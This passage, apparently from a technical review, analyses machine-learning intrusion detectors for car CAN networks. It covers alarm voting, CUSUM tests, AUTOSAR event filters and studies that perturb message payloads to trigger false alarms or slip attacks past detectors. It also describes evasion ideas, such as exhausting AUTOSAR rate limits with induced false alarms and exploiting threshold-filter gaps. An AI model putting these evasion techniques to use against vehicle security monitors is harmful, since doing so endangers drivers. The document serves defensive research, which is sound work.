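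Which detector is better can also depend on the base rate. On the same test frames, Hossain and Moriano's neural network raised 384 false alarms but missed 3,781 attack frames, against 1,683 for extra trees. It raised 545 fewer false alarms than extra trees but missed 2,098 more attack frames, so it was the better choice only if a false alarm is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a miss. At one malicious frame in a million, the network would raise about 1,210 fewer false alarms per million frames and miss only 0.14 more attack frames. It would then be the better choice unless one missed frame is worse than about 8,600 false alarms.

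Some false alarms do less harm than the count suggests. *can-fp* found that many occur during real attacks, when forged messages come between genuine ones and make the genuine ones look abnormal. The detector is right that an attack is happening but flags the wrong frames. Excluding these alarms significantly improved the false-alarm rate for several models. Excluding them is reasonable if the response to an alarm is a warning, but not if it is to destroy the flagged frame, which in these cases is genuine. The explanation also applies only to detectors that use timing or sequence, so it does not cover the extra-trees detector, which classifies each payload on its own.

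### Gathering evidence over several frames

When attacks are rare, acting on every alarm wastes resources, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this problem in office networks. A car can also wait for more evidence, if only for milliseconds.

One alarm from the extra-trees detector multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, 0.887/0.0021, or about 430. Under the invented cost table, that is enough to justify a log entry but not a warning to the driver. If the errors are independent, two alarms multiply the odds by about 185,000, and three by about 80 million, which is enough to justify even stopping the car.

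The simplest version is a vote, which raises an alarm if at least $k$ of the last $n$ frames look malicious. If each harmless frame has an independent chance $p$ of looking malicious, a window of harmless frames causes a false alarm with probability

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

In this example, $p$ = 0.2% and each separate window contains ten frames, so 200 windows pass each second. For the attack, we assume that five of the ten frames are malicious and that the detector catches each of those five with probability 88.7%.

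| Frames needed out of 10 | Average time between false alarms | Attack windows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 seconds | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 28 seconds | 99.9% |
| 3 | 88 minutes | 98.8% |
| 4 | 17 days | 90% |
| 5 | 20 years | 55% |

Requiring three flagged frames instead of one makes false alarms about 20,000 times rarer and loses only about 1% of attack windows. It delays the alarm by up to 5 milliseconds, or longer if the detector votes separately for each identifier, since ten frames of a message sent every 10 milliseconds take a tenth of a second. Voting can also miss an attack that needs only one or two frames.

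### The cumulative-sum test

A fixed window forgets everything that happened before it. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total of the evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{attack})}{P(x_t \mid \text{harmless})}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the test's input at frame $t$, such as a score or whether the detector raised an alarm. The test raises its own alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The test suits small hardware because it stores only one number.

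The average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ frames. In harmless traffic, the likelihood ratio of a run of frames averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches $e^h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. A new run starts each time the sum returns to zero, so a false alarm takes at least $e^h$ runs on average, each at least one frame long.

The detection delay is roughly $h/D$ frames, where $h$ is the threshold and $D$ is the average amount that a frame adds to the sum during an attack. The delay therefore grows only in proportion to $h$, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially with it.

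Suppose again that 0.2% of harmless frames raise an alarm and that half the frames during an attack are malicious. About 44% of frames during the attack then raise an alarm. Each alarm adds 5.4 to the sum and each frame without one subtracts 0.59, for an average gain of 2.1 per frame. Setting $h$ to 22.7 keeps false alarms from the sum at least 1,000 hours apart on average, and detection takes about 11 frames, or 5.5 milliseconds. Making these false alarms a thousand times rarer would delay detection by only three or four more frames.

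However, these step sizes assume a particular strength of attack. If malicious frames make up less than about a tenth of the traffic, the sum drifts down instead of up, and the test may take a very long time to respond. A designer can retune the test for weaker attacks, but the delay grows. For an attack in which 1% of frames are malicious, the retuned test needs about 2,400 frames, or 1.2 seconds.

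### When the errors are not independent

If errors are independent and each has a 0.2% chance, the chance of three in a row is 8 in a billion, or about one such run every 17 hours at 2,000 frames a second. But a channel that stays shifted affects every frame that contains it, so the errors cluster.

Suppose that a fault raises the alarm rate on harmless frames to 37%, as the four-deviation shift did in the eight-channel example, and that one trip in a thousand has such a fault. The chance of three errors in a row, averaged over all trips, becomes

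$$0.999 \times 0.002^3 + 0.001 \times 0.37^3 \approx 0.000000008 + 0.00005$$

The fault term is more than 6,000 times as large as the other term. Once the fault is present, a three-in-ten vote raises a false alarm in 78% of windows. The CUSUM test also fails, because its sum grows by about 1.6 per frame and reaches the threshold of 22.7 after about 14 frames. The test was designed to raise one false alarm in 1,000 hours, but with the fault present it raises one within 7 milliseconds.

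Repeated frames add to the problem because a detector that judges each frame alone always gives the same answer for the same bytes. If a stuck sensor sends one unfamiliar payload a hundred times, the detector repeats the same false alarm a hundred times, and the vote counts each one as separate evidence. Voting also can't catch an attack that keeps repeating a payload the detector classifies as normal.

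A designer could limit the nuisance by allowing only one alarm per trip, but an attack after that alarm would go unreported. Lengthening the window does not help either, because the fault lasts longer than the window.

### Event filtering before reporting

AUTOSAR, an alliance of car makers and suppliers, standardises this remedy in its software specifications, which include an intrusion detection manager. Detectors and other software report security events to the manager, which filters them. Events that pass the filter can be stored in local memory, sent to a reporting unit that may forward them to the manufacturer's security centre, or both.

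AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) explains the threshold filter in terms close to the argument for voting. Normal operation may trigger some events regularly, and only a departure from their usual frequency might indicate an incident. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024) gives the exact behaviour of the filters, which manufacturers can switch on as needed. They apply in this order:

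| Filter | Effect | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| State | Drops events while the control unit is in a listed state | Attacks during that state |
| Sampling | Forwards the first event and then every $n$th | The events in between |
| Aggregation | Merges the events of one type in an interval into one event with a count | The details of all but the first or last event |
| Threshold | Drops the first $p-1$ events of one type in each interval and forwards the rest | Attacks that cause fewer than $p$ events per interval |
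| Rate and traffic limits | Drop events above a set number or volume of data | Real events during a flood of false ones |

The threshold filter is a vote over fixed intervals, and its count resets to zero at the end of each one. With $p$ = 3, if two events occur just before an interval ends and two more occur just after, the filter forwards none of the four, even though they came in quick succession. The filter also counts each event type separately, so it would forward nothing from an attack that produced two events of each of five types.

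The filters can interact because sampling comes before the threshold and leaves each event's count unchanged. If a manufacturer forwards every third event and sets $p$ to 3, the first event to pass both filters after start-up is the seventh, provided all seven fall in one interval.

Rate and traffic limits apply to all event types on a control unit combined. A shifted channel that causes thousands of false alarms could therefore use up the allowance and keep a real attack elsewhere from being reported. An adversary could also trigger these false alarms on purpose. The limits affect only transmission, so the car may still hold a copy of the report if the manufacturer has also chosen local storage. When buffers are full, the manager can be set to discard the least severe event first, but this helps only if the false alarms are of a less severe type than the real attack.

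The manager can report when it loses events because a buffer is full or a traffic limit is exceeded. The 2024 specification lists no such report for events that the sampling or threshold filter drops, so a security centre that receives nothing may be unable to tell a car with no events from one whose events stayed just below the threshold.

AUTOSAR states that the manager cannot determine on its own whether a system has been compromised, because it cannot interpret the data attached to an event. It counts alarms from a broken sensor the same way as alarms caused by an attacker, and the security centre has to tell them apart.

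## Experiments that alter CAN messages

The figures for one shifted channel came from a calculation on an invented detector. Two studies have measured something similar on recorded CAN traffic by changing each payload slightly and counting the detectors' errors. Aloraini and Javed (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, altered 14.2 million harmless frames and got false alarms on up to 89% of them. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this on a vehicle network before. In February 2026 Hossain and Moriano tested the same five types of detector on other recordings. They got false alarms on at most about 2% of harmless frames, but the detectors missed many altered attacks, in some cases all of them. They cite the earlier study but do not discuss why their results differ.

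### How the studies compute a small change

Both studies change only the payload bytes of a message. They keep the identifier and the length code unchanged because control units respond only to a fixed set of identifiers and a message's length is set in advance. Each byte has a value from 0 to 255, which can change by at most 1 in one run and at most 5 in another. All eight bytes can change at once, so this disturbance differs from one in which a single channel goes far out of range.

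The one-step method (the fast gradient sign method) uses the detector's loss $L$, a number that grows as the detector's answer gets further from the correct label $y$. With a limit of $\epsilon$ per byte, the altered payload is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each byte raises the loss. Each byte moves by the full limit in that direction, or stays the same if its gradient is zero.

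The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings any byte that has changed too much back within the limit. Projected gradient descent does the same but starts from a random point within the limit.

Decision trees have no useful gradient, because their output changes only where a byte crosses a split, so the tree-specific method uses the tree's structure. It starts at the leaf the frame reaches, goes back up the tree, and looks in a neighbouring branch for a leaf with a different output. It then changes only the inputs that are on the wrong side of a split for reaching that leaf. *ART decision tree classifier attack*, an example notebook, shows this on a small tree with four inputs, where changing the sample (4, 4, 1, 1) to (4, 1.9, 0.9, 1) changes the output.

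The second input in that example moved by 2.1 because the split was that far away. In a CAN frame, the nearest useful split could be 100 away. Both teams used a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its documentation lists no limit per input for this method, only an offset that sets how far past the split the new value lands. Aloraini and Javed also give results for this method at 1 and 5, but don't explain how they applied those numbers. If they used them as the offset, some bytes may have moved much further than 5.

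### The first study: false alarms on most harmless frames

Aloraini and Javed used the Car Hacking dataset, the most common test data for such detectors. It contains real traffic from one car and has 16.6 million frames, 14% of them from attacks. The detectors read the identifier, the length code and the eight data bytes, and label each frame as normal or as one of four attacks: flooding, fuzzing (random messages), a forged gear display or a forged engine-speed display.

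Four of the five detectors are built from decision trees: a single tree, a random forest, extra trees and XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The fifth is a small neural network with four hidden layers of 16 units and about 1,100 adjustable parameters. Neither study reports the memory or running time of its detectors, and a forest of full-grown trees can be large.

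On clean test data, the detectors' F1 scores ranged from 99% to 100%, and the random forest and extra trees detectors made no errors on nearly 5 million frames. Aloraini and Javed then altered every harmless frame in the dataset, including those used to train the detectors. The table gives the share of altered frames that raised an alarm.

| Detector | False alarms before alteration | One step, limit 1 | One step, limit 5 | Random start, limit 5 | Tree-specific, "5" |
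|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 frame | 32% | 68% | 17% | 89% |
| Extra trees | 0 | 4% | 64% | 0.8% | 75% |
| Random forest | 0 | 55% | 66% | 8% | 61% |
| XGBoost | 0 | 46% | 49% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Neural network | 914 frames | 2% | 39% | 8% | 26% |

A random forest made no false alarms on 14.2 million frames, but made them on more than half of those frames after each byte was changed by at most 1. Clean accuracy did not reveal this weakness because it measures whether harmless frames fall on the right side of the detector's boundary, not how close to the boundary they lie.

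Against the neural network at limit 5, the one-step method caused false alarms on 39% of frames, the iterative method on 25% and the random-start method on 8%. This order is odd because a search that takes many steps should do about as well as a single step or better under the same limit, at least when it attacks the model whose gradient it follows. The two longer searches evidently missed many changes that would have worked, so even 39% is a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve within the limit.

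### The second study: few false alarms, many missed attacks

The second study uses recordings from ROAD, a dataset that Hollifield, Verma and colleagues (2021, *Poster*) collected at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from a single undisclosed car. They confirmed that each attack had a physical effect. Hossain and Moriano took six attack scenarios from ROAD, with about 1.5 million harmless frames and 50,000 attack frames. Their payload-only detectors output either "normal" or "malicious".

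The detectors were weaker even on unaltered test frames, where extra trees produced 929 false alarms and 1,683 misses, and the neural network produced 384 false alarms and 3,781 misses. The other three tree models performed almost the same as extra trees.

Hossain and Moriano altered both harmless and attack frames, using the one-step, iterative and random-start methods but not the tree-specific one. They computed the changes using a neural network and fed the same altered frames to the tree models. The table shows selected cases at a limit of 5. The clean rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

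| Attack and detector | Missed, clean | Missed, one step | Missed, random start | False alarms, clean | False alarms, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, extra trees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Speedometer at maximum, extra trees | 3% | 1% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Speedometer at maximum, random forest | 3% | 0.2% | 53% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Reverse light on, extra trees | 2% | 2% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
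| Reverse light on, decision tree | 2% | 2% | 95% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Reverse light off, extra trees | 43% | 44% | 99.7% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Coolant at maximum, neural network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.8% |

The 1.8% in the last row is the highest false-alarm rate in the study. At 2,000 frames a second, it amounts to 36 false alarms every second if an adversary alters all the traffic, or about two a second if the adversary controls one unit that sends 100 frames a second. Hossain and Moriano nonetheless describe the detectors as robust to induced false alarms, and 1.8% is small compared with 89%.

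Averages also understate what a deliberate attacker could do. These detectors always give the same answer for the same payload, so an attacker who finds one payload that triggers an alarm can keep sending it, even if 98% of the others would have failed.

### Problems with the second study's counts

Hossain and Moriano's success rate is the share of altered frames that the detector gets wrong, including frames it already got wrong before the alteration. This matters most in the coolant scenario, where the neural network missed all six altered attack frames. The paper calls this a complete failure to detect them, but the network had also missed all 88 original attack frames and raised no alarms at all on the clean recording. The alteration therefore cannot have made detection worse, and six frames would be too few to measure an effect anyway.

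The tree models have a similar problem with the attack that forges the reverse light as "off". All four missed between 43% and 44% of its frames before any alteration, probably because "reverse light off" is a normal message whenever the car is not in reverse. A detector that receives one payload at a time, without the gear or any earlier frames, cannot distinguish the forged message from a real one. Only the random-start method changed the miss rates much. After the one-step alteration, three of the models missed 43.8% of frames and the random forest missed 44.8%.

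In the scenario with the reverse light forged as "on", the one-step method seems to have had no effect on the tree models' misses. The decision tree missed 273 attack frames both before and after. The random forest missed 258 both times, extra trees 273 and XGBoost 324. The counts were the same at limit 1 and limit 5, and under the iterative method.

One possible explanation is that many of the frames never changed. When a neural network is almost certain of its answer, its gradient can become so small that the computer stores it as zero. The one-step and iterative methods then leave the frame unchanged. The random-start method still alters the frame because it begins by adding random noise. If this happened, much of the damage under the random-start method may have come from that noise rather than from a search for weak spots. A test with random noise alone would settle this, but Hossain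 and Moriano do not report one.

Some error counts fell after the alteration. With the random-start method at limit 1, extra trees produced 165 false alarms on the altered speedometer recording, compared with 1,026 on the clean version. A fall is possible because changes computed on a neural network can by chance push a frame away from a tree's splits. Part of the fall also comes from a smaller sample. The paper reports discarding frames that violated the CAN constraints, and its rates imply that only about 6,400 of the 10,605 "reverse light off" attack frames remained. In a scenario with four forged wheel speeds, no altered attack frames remained, so the study has no result for missed attacks there. It is unclear why so many frames failed the check, since the method already clips every byte to the permitted range.

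The most serious problem is a Matthews coefficient that does not match the error rates reported with it. For the decision tree in the "reverse light on" scenario, after the one-step method at limit 1, the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, a miss rate of 1.8% and a coefficient of 0.117. Those two error rates would give a coefficient of about 0.93. For the coefficient to be 0.117, the tree would have to raise alarms on roughly two thirds of harmless frames with the same miss rate, or miss more than 90% of the attack frames with the same false-alarm rate.

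Hossain and Moriano computed the error counts on separate sets of harmless and attack frames but the coefficient on a combined set, so the two may describe differently altered frames. The counts and coefficients agree well for clean frames, but often not for altered ones. If the low coefficients are correct, the false-alarm result could be much closer to Aloraini and Javed's than it appears from the counts. The code is public, so someone could check this.

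### Why the two results might differ

Taking the counts at face value, the gap is very large, and the two studies differ in several ways that could contribute to it.

| | Aloraini and Javed | Hossain and Moriano |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Car Hacking | ROAD |
| Share of attack frames | 14% | 3.2% |
| Inputs | Identifier, length code, eight bytes | Eight bytes |
| Possible answers | Normal or one of four attacks | Normal or malicious |
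| Altered frames | Harmless only | Harmless and attack |
| Tree-specific method | Yes | No |
| Source of the gradients | Not stated | A neural network |
| Rounding to whole numbers | Not mentioned | Yes |

The tree-specific method produced the two highest false-alarm rates in the first study, 89% and 75%, but it cannot explain the difference between the two studies. With the one-step method alone, false alarms occurred on 39% to 68% of frames at limit 5 in the first study and on at most 0.6% in the second.

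Using a neural network to compute changes for the trees probably does not explain it either. According to the toolbox's documentation, the one-step method needs a model with gradients, which trees do not have. Aloraini and Javed must therefore have taken the gradients from another model, most likely their own neural network, before feeding each set of altered frames to all five detectors. If so, both studies tested the trees on changes designed for a different model, and in the first study those changes still worked.

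The kind of fuzzing in the training data is a better candidate explanation. Fuzzing normally means sending random identifiers with random payloads, and the fuzzing class in the Car Hacking data appears to consist of such messages. A detector trained on it learns to treat almost any payload unlike the recorded normal ones as an attack. Changing a harmless payload by a few units per byte can therefore be enough to make the detector classify it as fuzzing. This fits Aloraini and Javed's observation that the detectors mostly mistook the altered frames for fuzzing or forged displays.

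In ROAD, by contrast, the fuzzing frames have random identifiers but always the same payload, with all eight bytes at 255. The forged speedometer and coolant signals are also at 255. A detector trained on these frames is unlikely to learn to associate an unfamiliar payload with an attack unless some bytes are near 255, and a harmless byte that changes from 90 to 95 is still far below that. If this explanation is right, the Car Hacking detectors raise more false alarms because they learned to associate unfamiliar payloads with attacks, which would also help them detect new attacks. The ROAD detectors would raise few alarms on harmless changes but would probably also miss many new attacks.

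The identifier could have a similar effect. A detector that reads it can learn, for example, that a particular message always has a 0 in its third byte, so a 1 there looks wrong. A detector that reads only payloads sees those of all messages mixed together, and may mistake an altered payload for a normal payload of another message. This would make it less sensitive to small changes and less accurate on clean data, as in the second study.

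The higher share of attack frames in the Car Hacking data may make its detectors more prone to raise alarms. The number of possible labels probably matters less, since a harmless frame that gets any of the four attack labels counts as one false alarm. Rounding could matter for methods that produce fractions, because a value of 127.501 may cross a tree's split at 127.5, while a real CAN byte can only be 127 or 128. But the one-step method adds or subtracts whole numbers, so rounding does not explain the difference in its results.

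### An experiment that would decide

The simplest way to find the cause of the large gap is to run one procedure on both datasets and change one feature of the design at a time. The first comparison should use the same eight inputs, two answers and one-step method on Car Hacking and ROAD. If the gap remains, the recordings are the cause, and the Car Hacking detectors would next be retrained without the fuzzing frames. A sharp drop in false alarms would then confirm the explanation about random payloads. If the gap instead disappears, the likely cause is the identifier or the attack labels, and adding each back separately would show which.

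At limit 1, the experiment could also test every variant of a frame instead of using gradients. Each of the eight bytes can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, so a frame has at most $3^8 = 6{,}561$ variants. Testing them all for the 450,554 harmless test frames in the second study would take about 3 billion evaluations, or fewer because many payloads repeat, which is feasible for models this small. This would give the exact share of frames that some permitted change can turn into a false alarm, for both trees and neural networks. It would also give the share of random changes that cause a false alarm, which is more relevant to harmless drift.

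At limit 5, each frame has $11^8$ (about 214 million) variants, too many to try for a whole dataset. A random sample of them would still be a useful control.

### Tree models and neural networks compared

Aloraini and Javed consider the neural network and XGBoost best suited for vehicles because, when messages were altered, the neural network's false-alarm rate never exceeded 39% and XGBoost's never exceeded 49%. Hossain and Moriano prefer extra trees, which they regard as the best compromise between false alarms and missed attacks.

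Neither ranking is reliable, because not every detector was tested against changes designed for it. In the first study, extra trees raised no false alarms on 14.2 million frames altered by the random-start method at limit 1. The tree-specific method at the same nominal limit produced false alarms on 75% of those frames. Testing only the random-start method would have made extra trees look immune. Hossain and Moriano did not test the tree-specific method, so their good results for extra trees may be misleading for the same reason.

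XGBoost's low rate of 0.9% under the tree-specific method is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The toolbox's version of the method works on a single decision tree, so the changes were presumably designed for the study's decision tree and then reused on XGBoost. The one-step gradient method at limit 5 caused more false alarms in the other three tree models than in XGBoost. This counts against Aloraini and Javed's suggestion that gradient methods work well against XGBoost because its training involves gradient descent, as does the fact that a trained XGBoost model is still a set of trees whose output jumps at splits.

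The claim that extra trees keep their miss rate under alteration "generally below 0.6" does not match all of Hossain and Moriano's own results. In the "reverse light off" scenario, the rate reached 84% at limit 1 and 99.7% at limit 5. Extra trees still did clearly better than the other tree models on the speedometer and "reverse light on" attacks, and this advantage is worth testing with changes computed for extra trees.

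The neural network raised few false alarms in the second study partly because it raised few alarms of any kind. It missed 25% of clean test attacks, compared with 11% for extra trees. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate on clean frames before altering the frames, which neither study does.

### Is an alarm over an altered frame really false?

Both studies are open to the objection that a frame altered by someone with access to the CAN bus is part of an attack, so an alarm is correct. On this view, the 89% is closer to a detection rate than to a false-alarm rate.

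The objection is stronger than the small limits suggest, because a small change to a byte can greatly change its meaning. Each wheel speed in ROAD takes up two bytes, so changing the more significant byte by 5 changes the value by 1,280 units. The reverse light is a single bit, and changing a byte by 1 can flip one or more of the byte's bits. Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the altered messages keep their meaning, and Aloraini and Javed check only that their altered frames are valid CAN frames. Some of those frames could have made the car do something wrong, but nobody tested them on a vehicle.

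The same doubt applies to missed attacks. Altering a forged "reverse light on" frame might switch the light back off, in which case the detector is right to let it pass. The speedometer results are more convincing. Hollifield and colleagues rearranged the payload fields in the published recordings to hide the car's identity, but if the forged speed still occupies one byte, a change of at most 5 leaves it at 250 or above. The display would still be badly wrong, but the random forest missed 53% of these frames.

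Aloraini and Javed answer the objection by arguing that the harm comes from the vehicle's response. An adversary can cause harm by slightly altering a harmless frame if the detector then reports an attack and the car reacts inappropriately. A driver whose car brakes or shuts down a function on the motorway is affected in the same way whether or not the alarm was technically correct. The argument is reasonable for cars that react automatically, but the study did not include a vehicle or measure any response. If the car only logs alarms, an alarm about a tampered frame is useful.

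The answer also supports a broader conclusion than Aloraini and Javed need, that an adversary who can send altered frames could trigger the car's response at will even if the detector never made a false alarm. The adversary could send an obvious attack, such as a burst of random messages. The detector would be right to report it, and the car would react as it would to a false alarm. The protection against this is a response that does little harm when triggered on purpose.

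Subtle alterations help the adversary mainly when the source of the alarm matters. If the altered frame carries the brake unit's identifier, for instance, a workshop may replace a healthy brake unit, and a system that destroys suspicious frames may start removing genuine brake messages. Repeated alarms of this kind could also persuade a manufacturer to switch off the detector as unreliable, whereas an obvious attack would be a reason to keep it on.

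## Experiments on missed attacks and on retraining detectors

An adversary who wants to stay hidden alters the attack and leaves the harmless traffic alone. On the ROAD recordings, Hossain and Moriano found that small changes let many attacks past detectors that judge one payload at a time. Experiments show that detectors that read a sequence of messages can also be fooled, though this might be harder because an altered message also has to fit the messages around it. The usual fix is to retrain the detector on altered attacks, which restores detection in most published tests but may also cause more false alarms.

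### Attacks on detectors that read sequences

In June 2025 Longari and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano attacked two kinds of detectors that score sequences of payloads, predictors and autoencoders. They used recordings from two public datasets, ReCAN and Car Hacking. They computed the changes to the payloads from gradients and compared attackers with full, partial and no knowledge of the detector.

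Detection performance fell by up to 60% when the attacker had full knowledge, 39% with partial knowledge and 43% with none. Each figure is a worst case that one unusually weak detector can set, which may explain why the attacker with no knowledge did better than the one with partial knowledge. The figures measure the fall in performance, not the share of attacks missed, so they can't be compared directly with the miss rates on ROAD.

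Some altered attacks were easier to detect than the originals. One likely reason is that a change computed to lower a substitute model's score may raise the real detector's score. In a sequence, an altered message also affects the forecasts that follow it. For example, an invented predictor extends the trend of the last two speed readings. The car reports 50 km/h twice, and then an attacker forges a steady 80. The first two forged readings each miss the forecast by 30 and later ones match it, so the squared errors add up to 1,800. If the attacker changes the second forged reading to 95, it misses its forecast of 110 by only 15. But the next two forecasts are then wrong by 30 and 15, and the total rises to 2,250.

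Longari and colleagues also found that autoencoders resisted attacks better than predictors. This may be because a forecast depends only on earlier messages, so an attacker who knows the model can calculate the forecast in advance. An autoencoder reconstructs the message being checked, so any change to the message also changes the reconstruction it has to match. That would make evasion harder but not impossible, given the blind directions that Bouman and Heskes found in autoencoders.

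Altering a forged message to evade detection may also weaken the attack. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and an attacker wants the display to show 200. If the forged message escapes detection only after the attacker reduces the value to 60, the detector has prevented most of the harm without raising an alarm. Counting that message as a successful evasion would overstate the danger. The alteration weakens the attack less if the attacker can hide the forgery by changing other bytes and leave the forged speed as it is.

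On a live bus, the altered message also has to suit the traffic at the moment it is sent, so the attacker has little time to compute it. Longari and colleagues examined whether an attacker could prepare altered payloads in advance and time them to the traffic. They concluded that the constraints of a vehicle network make this difficult. An attacker working on recordings has unlimited time and knows what comes next, so results on recordings are closer to an upper limit on how well the same methods would work on a moving car.

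### Do changes computed on one detector fool another?

An attacker without access to the detector must find changes on a substitute model that also work against the detector. *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (Zenden, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested such changes on recordings from a 2010 Hyundai Sonata. The attacks were flooding, fuzzing and "malfunction", which forges the data of one particular message. Zenden and colleagues computed every change on a small neural network, then tried the altered attacks on that network and three other detectors.

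| Detector | What it reads | Effect of the altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | One message and the time since the last with that identifier | Largest loss of detection |
| Vote of five simple models | One message | Loss of detection, mainly for flooding |
| Convolutional network | 29 successive identifiers | Poorest result of the four on flooding, no effect on malfunction attacks |
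| Recurrent predictor | Successive messages with one identifier | No loss, and better detection of flooding |

In three of the four scenarios, Zenden and colleagues allowed only changes that should leave the attack working. For example, a flooding message kept its high priority and rapid timing. Changing two inputs was typically enough to get such a message past the small network. In the fourth scenario, they could change any input, including the timing, so some of those altered messages may no longer have been effective attacks.

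The convolutional network was immune to the altered malfunction attacks because the alterations changed only data bits, which that detector never reads. Its input was the same before and after the changes, so this immunity does not count as a strength.

Zenden and colleagues suggest that the recurrent predictor resisted the changes because it uses the relations between messages, which a change to a single message leaves mostly intact. However, they computed no changes for the predictor itself. Longari and colleagues attacked sequence detectors directly and found that predictors were the weaker kind. The result from Zenden and colleagues therefore shows that changes designed for a simple detector may not transfer to a sequence detector, but it does not show that reading sequences protects a detector against an attacker who targets it.

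The predictor also performed noticeably worse than the others on unaltered flooding. Its threshold was the 99th percentile of its errors in training, so its error exceeds the threshold on about 1% of normal messages. On a bus with 2,000 messages a second, predictors covering all the identifiers would raise about 20 false alarms a second.

### How retraining can raise false alarms

Tramèr proved that a separate check for altered input is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier, so most researchers try to improve the detector itself. In adversarial retraining, they compute altered versions of known attacks, label them as attacks and retrain the detector with these examples included.

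The altered attacks lie closer to harmless traffic than the originals do. To catch them, the detector may have to treat some of the region near harmless traffic as malicious, so harmless frames in that region raise alarms. A hypothetical detector with a single score illustrates this. Harmless and attack scores follow bell curves with means of 0 and 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 makes both error rates equal. An adversary can shift any score by 1.5, so altered attacks have a mean of 2.5. Retraining on these attacks moves the threshold to 1.25, halfway between 0 and 2.5.

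| Error | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Altered attacks missed | 31% | 11% |
| Unaltered attacks missed | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on unaltered harmless input | 2.3% | 11% |
| False alarms on altered harmless input | 31% | 60% |

A study that reported only missed attacks would present this as a clear success. A real detector may do better because it has many inputs and can learn to rely on the ones that an alteration leaves intact. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test it on harmless traffic, both before and after alteration.

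A fair test also has to use changes that the adversary computes for the retrained detector. Retraining moves the boundary, so changes computed for the old detector may fail even if equally small changes would fool the new one.

### Retraining detectors for brake-related messages

In *An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks*, Li, Lin and Xiong (2020) tested a detector that checks CAN signals for brake-related control units against altered attacks, then retrained it. The altered attacks cut the detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, to 2%. Retraining brought recall back to about 98%.

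Longari and colleagues identify the original detector as the one in *Long Short-Term Memory Neural Networks for False Information Attack Detection* (2019), which had an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 95% and a recall of 87%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% before any alterations. The recovery in recall does not show whether the false-alarm rate stayed that low, because a detector that raises an alarm on every input has a recall of 100%.

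*SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and more detailed study from the same university. The researchers decoded 20 signals, such as engine speed and steering angle, from traffic recorded in a Kia Soul, and cut about 32 minutes of it into overlapping ten-second windows. In half of the windows, they replaced up to one second of data in 11 signals related to braking and engine management with random values from the normal range. A recurrent network then classified each window as normal or attack.

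They retrained the network in rounds. In each round they altered randomly chosen training windows, added the altered versions to a growing collection, and trained on a mixture of altered and original windows. In one version they kept only the hard examples, those for which the network gave the correct answer a probability below 50%.

Besides the one-step and iterative methods, Dang and colleagues used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the detector's classification. It treats the boundary between the two classes as flat, moves the input towards the nearest point on it, and repeats until the classification changes. They also built a modified version that takes smaller steps. The table shows the share of test windows classified correctly.

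| Altered windows used in retraining | No alteration | One step | Iterative | DeepFool | Modified DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| One-step, all | 97.9% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| One-step, hard only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Iterative, all | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Iterative, hard only | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

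The fourth row shows most clearly the risk of testing a detector only with the method used in retraining. After retraining on iterative changes, the network correctly classified almost every window with those changes, but at most a quarter of the windows altered by either version of DeepFool. Choosing hard examples appears to help a great deal, although the paper does not prove that the benefit extends to methods outside the table.

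The high scores against DeepFool are also hard to interpret. DeepFool has no fixed limit on how much it may change the input, so with enough steps it should change the answer of almost any detector that can give both answers. Near-perfect accuracy therefore suggests that DeepFool failed to find such a change within its 50 steps, or that Dang and colleagues reused changes computed for the original network. They describe an attacker with full knowledge but do not say whether they computed new changes for each retrained network. A better measure would be how large a change the retrained network can withstand.

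Part of the defence operates at test time, when Dang and colleagues add computed noise to each window to disrupt the adversary's changes. Their formulas for the noise use the window's correct label, which a detector in a car does not have, and Dang and colleagues do not explain what replaces it. If they used the correct labels, the reported accuracy would not carry over to a vehicle.

### What the Kia results leave open about false alarms

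Dang and colleagues report accuracy after retraining, but no false-alarm rate. Accuracy on unaltered windows puts an upper limit on that rate, but the test is small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 190 windows and, if so, 99.5% means one error. If half the windows were harmless, about 95 could have caused a false alarm. Even if none did, and the windows were independent, that would only rule out rates above about 3%, which is nearly two false alarms a minute if the detector judges a new window every second. The evidence is weaker than that because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds, so they are not independent.

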